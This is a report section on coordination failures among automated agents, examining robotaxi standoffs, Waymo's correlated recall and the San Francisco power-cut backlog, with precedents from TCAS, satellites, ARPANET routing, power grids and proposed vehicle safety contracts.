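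If Dowling is right, this standoff began because one car made an ordinary error and got into the wrong lane, where it would have been in the way whatever any vehicle predicted. Mutual waiting may have prolonged it. The Cybercab couldn't reverse, the Waymo behind it was presumably waiting for it to move, and the Waymo in front had to back away or find a way round. The photos don't show how long this took. Although this is the only standoff here between software from two companies, the most worrying combination according to the game theory, a human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been just as stuck.

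Waymos probably meet each other most often in car parks and depots. In 2024, a group of them honked at one another in a San Francisco car park, which shows that they were reacting to each other but not that they were waiting for each other. EVwire mentions standoffs between Waymos in depots, and sometimes on streets, that usually leave the cars stranded until a remote operator steps in. Deadlocks would be expected to look like this, but EVwire mentions the standoffs only in passing and doesn't say how many there have been.

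### Collisions between automated vehicles

Two empty Waymos also collided at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport on 30 July 2025. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Crash at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* reports that Waymo confirmed the crash, which happened at low speed in a parking area and caused minor damage. Counting the contact in the San Francisco dead end, that makes two confirmed collisions between Waymos.

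Either incident could be a case of equilibrium mismatch, in which each car predicted that the other would stop. The low speeds make this somewhat less likely. A car that moves at 5 km/h and replans five times a second covers less than 30 centimetres between plans, so two such cars should have several chances to detect that their plans conflict. It seems at least as likely that a car misjudged the space around it while manoeuvring. If Huai and colleagues are right, the shared software must have a fault somewhere, but not necessarily in how it predicts other copies of itself.

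On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot at a Los Angeles intersection (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Waymo robo-taxi and sidewalk delivery robot collide in Los Angeles*). Landes's *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection* reports that the robot was crossing the street and trying to get onto the pavement, and calls the collision one of the first documented crashes between two different autonomous systems. It is unclear whether either machine was relying on the other to give way, and the Waymo may simply not have predicted a small robot at the kerb.

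### The same mistake by many cars

The best-documented case in a robotaxi fleet is a correlated failure. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was in the shared centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

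According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup stayed at a constant angle to the tow truck. The cause is well established because Waymo, which held the internal records, identified it, corrected it and reported it to NHTSA.

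The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Cars in a fleet can all share a defect, unlike the same number of human drivers. Suppose one driver in 1,000 would misjudge such a tow. If two drivers pass and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both hit the pickup is one in a million. Two cars with the same software will usually make the same mistake in the same situation, so the chance that both hit it is closer to one in 1,000.

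Identical software also made the problem easier to fix. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, faster than anyone could retrain 444 human drivers. The update came too late to prevent the second collision, which would have required a warning within minutes of the first.

In these crashes, both Waymos made an ordinary error in predicting what a third vehicle would do, much like the error in Cruise's left-turn crash. Mutual prediction played no part, because the tow truck did not react to the Waymos and the second Waymo was not responding to the first.

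In other cases, the evidence for a shared error is weaker:

- In April 2024, six Waymos blocked traffic heading for a motorway on-ramp in San Francisco. Zhou reports that human drivers got out and moved traffic cones so that they could get past.
- In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, told FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* that Waymos kept getting stuck while turning right at the same intersection. The cause is unknown.
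- In Atlanta, Waymos repeatedly drove around one cul-de-sac. When residents put up a traffic-calming figure, a dozen or more of the cars piled up there, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which draws on CBS News.

An error shared across a fleet would produce repeated stalls in one place, because every car runs the same software and encounters the same road layout. But the stalls could also have a cause at the site that would hold up any cautious driver.

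The largest queue appears in a video from November 2026, in which a Tesla driver passes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) suggests that the van had parked in the lane and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. He seems to have inferred this from the video.

If he is right, the queue could have formed even if only the first car refused to cross the line. Each of the other 22 had good reason to stop behind a stationary Waymo. None of them left the queue, which suggests a correlated failure, since a line of 23 human drivers would probably have included several willing to break the rule. There was no deadlock, because the van was not waiting for any of the cars. Route choice may have contributed too, since 23 Waymos must have picked the same street at about the same time. It may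 also have contributed to the incident in the Atlanta cul-de-sac.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

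Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. However, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for their answer. The outage caused a sudden rise in these requests, which led to a backlog.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state, asked for details. Waymo (2026) replied in January, and the city answered in February in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

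| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights fail | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
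| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of trouble with automated vehicles | SFMTA |

The trouble outlasted the suspension of service, probably because a robotaxi with no passenger still has to cross dark junctions to get home.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders manually retrieved the remaining cars. Waymo says the total includes stops for other reasons, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings involved no long stop, even if every long stop was at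 a dark signal.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a March 2026 hearing by San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. The account's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentages.

### How a backlog can stop a fleet

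A simple queue shows how this can happen without a fault in any individual car. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every 80 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, so cars rarely wait long.

In a power cut, each moving car instead sends a request every 20 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 30. Cars stand still while they wait for an answer, so the backlog grows until 200 are waiting and the 600 still moving send 30 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits nearly seven minutes. If moving cars sent a request every 10 minutes, 500 would be waiting at any moment, for nearly 17 minutes each.

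The numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has per car. The size of the remote team is based on requests that normally arrive at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once. Because the cars depend on a shared service, they fail together even if each is following a sensible rule.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. This can waste the staff's time, because if two cars are stuck one behind the other and an operator responds to the rear car first, it still can't move. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo told the supervisors at the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

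This could also turn a shared failure into a real deadlock if cars blocked each other in a circle after getting answers to their requests. Waymo's and the city's figures don't show whether this happened.

Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, but there were other theories about the cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut cars off from the remote staff. Smith raised the same possibility, and also said that the staff may have been able to reach the cars but the cars' software rejected their suggestions.

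The city's records give that account some indirect support. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. Waymo's staff were evidently overwhelmed, although the people who answer the hotline may not be the ones who assist the cars. The explanation is credible, but it rests mainly on Waymo's word because no independent investigator seems to have checked the cars' records.

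Waymo's account of the first few hours is also rather favourable to the company. It reported no notable problems at dark signals in that period, but firefighters had to move one of its cars at the substation at 2:20 pm. That car may have stopped for a reason unrelated to dark signals.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to notify cars that they are in a blackout area, so that they send fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake or a large fire could trigger a different kind of request across the whole fleet.

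### Blockages with other causes

On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymos again stood still all over San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that crowds leaving the fireworks had already jammed the streets. Waymos stuck there apparently ran out of battery, and staff and firefighters needed several hours to clear them.

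The pictures resemble those from the power cut, but here the congestion began before the cars stopped. An electric car driven by a person could also have run out of charge in the same jam, and better forecasts of what other cars would do in the next few seconds would not have given the stranded cars more charge. The company may have made the problem worse through poor planning, for example by sending out cars with too little charge.

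Single cars have caused blockages as well. Miami New Times reports that a Waymo reached the edge of its service area on a motorway on-ramp and stopped diagonally across the lane, trapping its passenger for 45 minutes. In Austin, a Waymo straddled the road in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, crept forward, stopped again and then turned into a car park. Its hesitation is not evidence that automated vehicles destabilise each other, although it might look like oscillation, because it involved only one automated car and a human driver.

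### Fleet sizes and crash rates

Standoffs between robotaxis should increase faster than the number of robotaxis. If 1% of the cars in an area are automated and they mix evenly with the rest, about one in 10,000 two-car encounters is between two automated cars. At 10%, about one in 100 is. Robotaxis cluster around depots and popular destinations, so the true shares are probably higher.

The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles, which gives a rough idea of the size of Waymo's driverless fleet in late 2023. By December 2025 Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Republic World (2025), and a 2026 recall for driving into flooded roads covered nearly 3,800. Alvarez reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 vehicles registered to its robotaxi service in Texas by late October 2026. Meetings between the two companies' cars are therefore likely to become routine in Austin,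 though they must have been rare a year or two earlier.

Waymo was providing 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025, according to Zhou, but only a handful of videos show its cars blocking each other. Long, conspicuous standoffs on public streets are therefore probably rare per ride. The videos are much weaker evidence of how common short standoffs are, because people have little time to film them and little reason to post them.

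Crash statistics are more plentiful and appear to favour robotaxis. Alvarez cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. This is the company's own comparison, and even if it is accurate, it is barely relevant to mutual prediction.

One reason is that nearly all those miles were presumably driven among human drivers. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is with another automated car, and these encounters are 20 times as likely as others to end in a crash. The overall crash rate would be only 1.9% higher than if all encounters carried the same risk as those others. A problem that would be severe in fully automated traffic could easily go unnoticed in today's average crash rate.

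Zhou reports that Waymo submitted over 1,400 crash reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and November 2025, and that the data didn't distinguish crashes with human-driven cars from crashes with other automated ones. In a typical narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the other vehicle is just "a passenger car". Someone could search the narratives for collisions between two Waymos, but a robotaxi from another company might appear as an ordinary car.

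The other reason is that crash rates don't count deadlocks. Two cars that wait for each other for 20 minutes add neither collisions nor miles to the record. Extra caution can even lower the crash rate while causing more standstills, as when two worst-case planners meet at a crossing. Crash rates also leave out the harm these standstills do to others, such as the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

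### Who counts standstills

Until late 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did not require robotaxi companies to submit detailed reports of incidents without a collision. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required them to report "stoppage events", which are stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The figure of 1,593 for the power cut comes from these reports.

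The category can't be used to count deadlocks, because it also includes cars waiting for staff, cars with a fault and, as Waymo's reply shows, cars in ordinary traffic jams. Waymo also argues that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. The category also leaves out short deadlocks. If the Miami Beach standoff lasted less than two minutes, it would not have counted, although it would have exceeded STCLocker's five-second threshold.

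Most of the data are not public either. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused to give the number of stalled cars at a CPUC conference in January 2026 because it considered this a trade secret. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but San Francisco still has no access to the time, place and duration of each stop. Platform Aeronaut, a website that collects robotaxi filings, warns that the public versions may have entire tables of numbers blacked out.

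SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes that many other incidents went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent things to do. About a quarter of the 42 reports mention more than one automated vehicle, but this doesn't mean that the vehicles were waiting for each other.

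A second set of records began in 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires companies to report each time a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September. Commercial fleets must give the time, the coordinates and the vehicle's identification number.

With those records, a researcher could search for two vehicles that stood still within a few metres of each other at the same time, even if they belonged to different companies. Each match would be a possible deadlock, which the cars' internal records could confirm or rule out. To calculate a failure rate from the confirmed cases, the researcher would also need to know how often automated vehicles meet and pass each other without trouble, and neither regulator appears to collect that number.

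## Records from aircraft, satellites, data networks and power grids

Robotaxis have shared streets in large numbers for only a few years. Pilots, satellite operators and network engineers have dealt for much longer with automated or rule-bound agents that react to each other's expected behaviour. Their records are useful partly because investigators could often find out why something failed, which outsiders can rarely do for a robotaxi standoff.

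### How TCAS picks opposite manoeuvres

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Its basic forecast is the time left before the aircraft meet, which it estimates by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft that are 13 kilometres apart and closing at 365 metres per second, for example, have about 36 seconds. As the time runs down, TCAS first warns the pilots of traffic and then issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which the pilots carry out by hand.

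If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how the two TCAS units avoid this:

1. The unit that first classifies the other aircraft as a threat picks a direction, based on the positions and vertical speeds of both aircraft.
2. It sends a radio message that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction, and repeats the message every second.
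3. The other unit checks for such a message before it chooses, and picks the permitted direction.

Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. Each transponder has a unique address, and the unit with the higher address then reverses its choice, so neither unit has to predict what the other will choose.

However, each TCAS unit does predict what its own pilots will do, by assuming that they will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but cause a few that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

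### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, with working collision-avoidance units (TCAS). Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives this account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

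| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend as TCAS commands "climb" | TCAS commands "descend", and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
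| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

This is a clear case of equilibrium mismatch. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. If both crews had followed it at the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have been 500 feet apart after about 17 seconds, with almost 20 seconds to spare. But the Tupolev crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing crew followed the TCAS plan, so both aircraft descended.

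The Tupolev crew discussed the conflict only briefly. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. According to the BFU, the crew's decision didn't take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite command. The controller couldn't correct the mistake because he didn't know about either TCAS command. He saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned to another aircraft.

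TCAS continued to predict that the Tupolev would climb, and issued an instruction to the Boeing crew to descend faster. The crew complied, which reduced the height difference between the aircraft.

The software could reverse its advisories only under certain conditions. For example, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost side by side and didn't meet the conditions, so TCAS never advised the Boeing to climb.

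The crews also had contradictory rules. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, but the operator's rules prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. International documents left pilots to use their own judgement. BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow the advisory whatever the controller says. IATA, the airlines' association, and the FAA now give the same guidance.

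Mutual prediction explains only about the last 40 seconds. The controller was covering two workstations alone because his colleague was resting, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone lines. BFU estimated that he would have had to give the instruction at least a minute earlier to keep the prescribed separation. If he had, TCAS would not have issued an alert.

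### Software that expects disobedience

Analysts at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had predicted the weakness in the reversal rules, according to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*. Monitoring programmes then found more cases, and by 2006 there were 12 known incidents in Europe, Japan and the United States. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that the weakness would cause about one collision every four years in Europe, but this estimate is very uncertain because it relied on just two incidents at one airline.

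The revised software makes a better forecast when an aircraft isn't obeying its advisory, because TCAS extrapolates the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of calculating as if it will comply. The revision also relaxes the rule about minimum separation, so TCAS can reverse its advisories when two aircraft are climbing or descending together.

Zeitlin and colleagues tested the change in simulated encounters between two aircraft with TCAS. The table shows near-collisions as a percentage of the number without TCAS. A near-collision here means the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

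| Simulated airspace | Both crews obey | One crew ignores TCAS, old software | One crew ignores TCAS, revised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard model | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The revised software helps, but much less than having both crews follow their advisories. If pilots always followed them, the old software would be very slightly safer. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the revised version is better once compliance drops below about 99%.

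Actual compliance is far lower. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data from busy European airspace to check 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For some kinds of advisory, crews responded correctly only about a third of the time. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that crews in the EUROCONTROL study flew 38% of all advisories correctly and 34% in the wrong direction.

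These figures depend partly on how strictly one judges a response. A crew that is climbing when TCAS commands a descent may need more than eight seconds to reach the required rate, so Michalski and Drozdowski also used a method that allows for this. They still found many incorrect responses, so pilots evidently remain unpredictable despite a clear rule and 20 years of publicity after Überlingen.

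Unlike robotaxi records, the same data include the total hours of operation needed to calculate a rate. In more than nine million flight hours, 1,084 encounters led to an advisory. Both aircraft received one in only 172 of these encounters, or about once per 52,000 flight hours.

Like the aircraft at Überlingen, two automated cars could each follow a sensible plan from a different source, for example if one obeyed a police officer's signal and the other obeyed the traffic light. But TCAS has advantages that cars from different companies usually lack, such as a common message format and a tie-breaker built into every unit. Aircraft can also escape vertically, and usually have half a minute to do it. At Überlingen, the two computers had agreed on a workable plan, but it failed because the controller didn't know about it and one crew didn't follow it.

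### Aeolus and Starlink

Satellite operators have more time. They forecast orbits days ahead, estimate the probability of each possible collision, and move a satellite if the probability is too high. The European Space Agency (ESA) typically does so when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000.

In late August 2019, tracking data showed that ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus would pass close to Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. SpaceX said afterwards that the estimated probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000 when the two operators first exchanged emails, and that both considered a manoeuvre unnecessary. New tracking data then raised the estimate to more than 1 in 1,000. SpaceX's operator missed the later messages because of a fault in the company's paging system. ESA had not heard of any manoeuvre by SpaceX, so it raised Aeolus's orbit on 2 September, and the satellites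 passed safely.

The satellites would almost certainly have missed each other even without the manoeuvre. The incident mattered because the two operators had no agreed rule for who should move. If both had moved without telling each other, their corrections could have cancelled out, as when two pedestrians step to the same side. If each had expected the other to move, neither would have. ESA avoided both outcomes by acting on the assumption that SpaceX would do nothing, which happened to be correct.

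In this case people were making the decisions by email, and an ordinary software fault interrupted them. The satellites weren't predicting each other.

### Who moves

In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed which of their spacecraft would move to avoid a collision. Starlink satellites move out of the way, either automatically or on command, and NASA's spacecraft stay on their predicted paths unless SpaceX says that it can't manoeuvre. NASA promised to stay on course so that two spacecraft wouldn't dodge into each other.

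This works like a rule that the turning car gives way. SpaceX doesn't have to predict NASA's decisions, because NASA has already made them. But it covers only two operators, and it works because their roles are different. If two constellations both had software that always moved first, they would need another way to decide which one moves.

Automated manoeuvres can also make a satellite harder for others to predict. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites that year. It said that the second satellite was manoeuvring continuously and that its strategy was unknown. The United States said the approaches had not been dangerous enough to require a warning.

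Operators now deal with this mainly by sharing their plans. They upload predicted paths, including intended manoeuvres, to a screening service that compares them and warns operators of close approaches. Starlink satellites use these warnings to plan their own avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that its satellites performed 144,404 such manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, or nearly 800 a day. Most of these did not prevent a collision, because SpaceX acts at a far lower collision probability than ESA does.

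The system works less well when an operator doesn't take part. In December 2025, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and that the launch operator hadn't coordinated with SpaceX. In January 2026, SpaceX said that another operator that didn't share its plans had moved a satellite five hours before a close approach, reducing the predicted distance from about 9,000 metres to 60. SpaceX says that its own tracking network detected the change and that the Starlink satellite planned a new manoeuvre within an hour.

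SpaceX has an interest in showing that its system works, but the case illustrates how much the available time matters. A forecast that becomes wrong five hours before an encounter is easy to correct if someone notices, while cars at a junction may have two seconds to react. Satellites also never have to stop and wait for each other, so they can't deadlock. Assigning roles before an encounter and publishing a planned path that others can rely on are valuable on roads too.

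### ARPANET routing by measured delay

The ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, had a problem much more like the route-choice oscillation on roads. From 1979, each of its computers measured the average delay on its outgoing lines over ten-second periods and reported changes to the rest of the network. Every computer then sent its messages, split into small packets, along the route with the lowest total delay.

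In *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989), Khanna and Zinky explain why this method failed under heavy load. It assumed that the reported delay on a line would stay about the same after every computer had reacted to it. This was nearly true in light traffic, because the delay hardly depended on the load, but in heavy traffic the reaction changed the delay greatly.

If two lines connect the eastern and western halves of the network, traffic can flip between them as it did in the two-route example with cars. The network then uses only one line at a time, even though it needs both.

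The revised method, which the ARPANET adopted in 1987, still measured delay but reacted to it much less:

- It averaged each new measurement with earlier ones.
- It limited how far a line's reported cost could change in a single update, to roughly half the cost of crossing one ordinary line.
- It capped the cost of a crowded line, so that a fully loaded line looked at most about three times as expensive as an idle one.

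These limits worked because alternative routes differed in length. Suppose 100 streams of traffic use one line, and their best detours are spread evenly between zero and four extra lines. If routers suddenly treat that line as ten lines longer, all 100 streams leave. If they treat it as half a line longer, only 12 or 13 leave, and the next measurement shows whether more should follow.

Khanna and Zinky found that the network carried about 13% more traffic after the change, yet the average round-trip delay fell by nearly half. Other conditions may also have changed, but an improvement that large is hard to explain without the new method. Traffic could still oscillate under heavy load, though within much narrower limits.

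This is probably the best evidence from any of these fields that damping can fix a self-defeating prediction. It applies directly to navigation software, with the important difference that one organisation could update every routing computer in the ARPANET, while no navigation company can update its competitors' software. A company that reacts slowly to a jam might also lose customers to one that reacts quickly.

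The ARPANET's fix, damping, is less useful for cars at a crossing. The network could divide packets between two lines in any proportion, so it needed a stable split. At a crossing, only one car can go first, and damping alone doesn't decide which.

### Electricity demand that moves together

Power grids must balance supply and demand at every moment. One way is to charge customers the current wholesale price, so that they or their appliances use less power when it is scarce. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter showed in *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (2012) that such pricing can make prices and demand less stable.

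In a simplified version, the grid operator sets the next hour's price assuming demand will stay the same. Suppose the price rises by 2 cents for each extra gigawatt of demand, and customers cut their demand by 0.6 gigawatts for each extra cent. If the price starts 5 cents too high, demand falls 3 gigawatts below its balanced level, so the operator sets the next price 6 cents too low. Demand then rises too much, and the following price is 7.2 cents too high. If customers cut demand by only 0.4 gigawatts per cent, each error is 20% smaller than the last, and the price settles.

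To state the general condition, Roozbehani and colleagues divide how strongly consumers respond to price by how strongly producers do. Prices settle if this ratio stays below one. In the example, consumers respond by 0.6 gigawatts for each one-cent change in price and producers by 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. The earlier speed model has the same kind of threshold.

The operator could pass on only half of each price change, which would lower the ratio to 0.6. But customers would then have less reason to save power during a real shortage. A better forecast of how customers will respond would also help, because the instability comes from assuming they won't respond.

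The model shows only what could happen on a grid if a great many customers responded automatically. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct evidence from a field experiment, although it used fixed price periods instead of constantly changing prices. Some owners of electric cars paid less to charge them at off-peak times. They moved their charging to those hours, but many cars then charged at once, creating new peaks that were higher than the old ones and put more strain on local equipment. The problem went away when a central system scheduled the charging instead, and the owners tolerated this well.

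Britain requires new home chargers to add a random delay, by default of up to ten minutes, before they respond to a scheduled start or a price signal. If 10,000 cars start charging at once at 7 kilowatts each, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. With the delay, it rises by about 7 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid time to adjust. However, charging usually takes hours, so all the cars are still charging together after ten minutes, and the delay barely lowers the peak.

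The experiment resembles a fleet in which every car takes the route that was empty a moment ago. It is less like a crossing, because no charger has to predict what any other individual charger will do.

Data centres caused a different problem in July 2024, when faults on a power line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip briefly several times. According to NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup power almost simultaneously. Many had protection systems that switched over after a set number of disturbances within a minute, and someone then had to reconnect these data centres to the grid by hand. The grid suddenly had too much power, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

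This was a correlated failure, like the one in Waymo's fleet during the San Francisco power cut. Each data centre's response was meant to protect its own equipment and did not depend on predicting what the others would do. Different settings at different sites would have spread out the responses.

### The Flash Crash

The best-known market case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. A joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how an automated programme began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, raising the volume, which could make the programme sell faster. A five-second trading pause helped to stop the fall. People still disagree about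 the causes. The exchange disputed that the large sale had set off the crash, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't start it. Prosecutors later said a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by placing orders he intended to cancel, but it is unclear how much difference he made.

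## Methods for preventing coordination failures

TCAS works because both aircraft carry units that follow the same protocol, including the same tie-breaking rule. Cars have no protocol that every manufacturer uses. Engineers have proposed several partial substitutes, which either settle which car goes first or make a wrong prediction about the other car less dangerous.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

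In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses as formulas duties such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting in recklessly. A vehicle's planner may use any forecast to choose a manoeuvre, but it must reject manoeuvres that violate the formulas.

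For one car following another, the formula is

safe gap = *u*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*u* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*).

Here *u* is the follower's speed and *v* is the leader's. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms add up to the follower's longest stopping distance, and the last term is the leader's shortest stopping distance.

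If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the follower responds in half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 23 metres. A follower that keeps this gap doesn't need to predict whether the leader will brake, because it can stop in time if the leader does.

The main support for RSS is a proof that no collisions occur if every car follows the rules. The proof depends on the braking values that manufacturers assume. If the follower's manufacturer assumes that leaders never brake harder than 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 19 metres. If a leader from another company then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap could be four metres too short, even though each car obeyed its own version of the rules.

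IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses part of this problem. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. But it doesn't set the values, so two companies can both comply and still choose different ones.

RSS also does little about deadlock. One of its principles is that a driver should give the right of way but not take it by force, so a car with priority must still brake if another car fails to yield. This prevents crashes, but two cars can stop for each other and stay there without breaking any of the distance rules.

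Ordinary priority rules can create a deadlock. In many countries, drivers at an unmarked crossroads must give way to traffic from the right. If four cars arrive together, one from each direction, each has another on its right, so all four will wait if they apply the rule literally. A wait-for graph can detect this kind of cycle.

### Assume-guarantee profiles

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) proposes a contract that deals with deadlock as well as safety. Each car has a profile of what it assumes about others and what it guarantees in return. It assumes that others won't make a collision inevitable and that they will usually, but not always, obey the law. It guarantees that it won't make a collision inevitable either, and that it will break the law only to avoid an otherwise inevitable collision or, if it can do so safely, to get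 out of a deadlock.

A group of cars is compatible if each car's guarantees fall within what all the others assume. The cars in the braking example above are incompatible because the leader may brake at 8 m/s², which is outside the follower's assumption. Under the contract, a car that causes a crash by breaking its guarantee is to blame.

To choose an action, a car uses a ranked list of properties, for example safety first, then avoiding deadlock, then obeying the law. It compares two actions on the first property and moves to the next only if they are equal. It therefore chooses a safe but illegal way out of a deadlock over waiting legally, but never chooses an unsafe way out over waiting.

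This still doesn't always determine who goes. In one of the paper's examples, debris blocks car Y's lane, and Y can pass it only by crossing into the path of an oncoming car, X. Car X can keep its speed, which leaves Y room to pass, or accelerate, which doesn't. In one equilibrium X keeps its speed and Y passes, and in the other X accelerates and Y stays. Both cars know each other's priorities, but neither can predict from them which equilibrium the other will choose.

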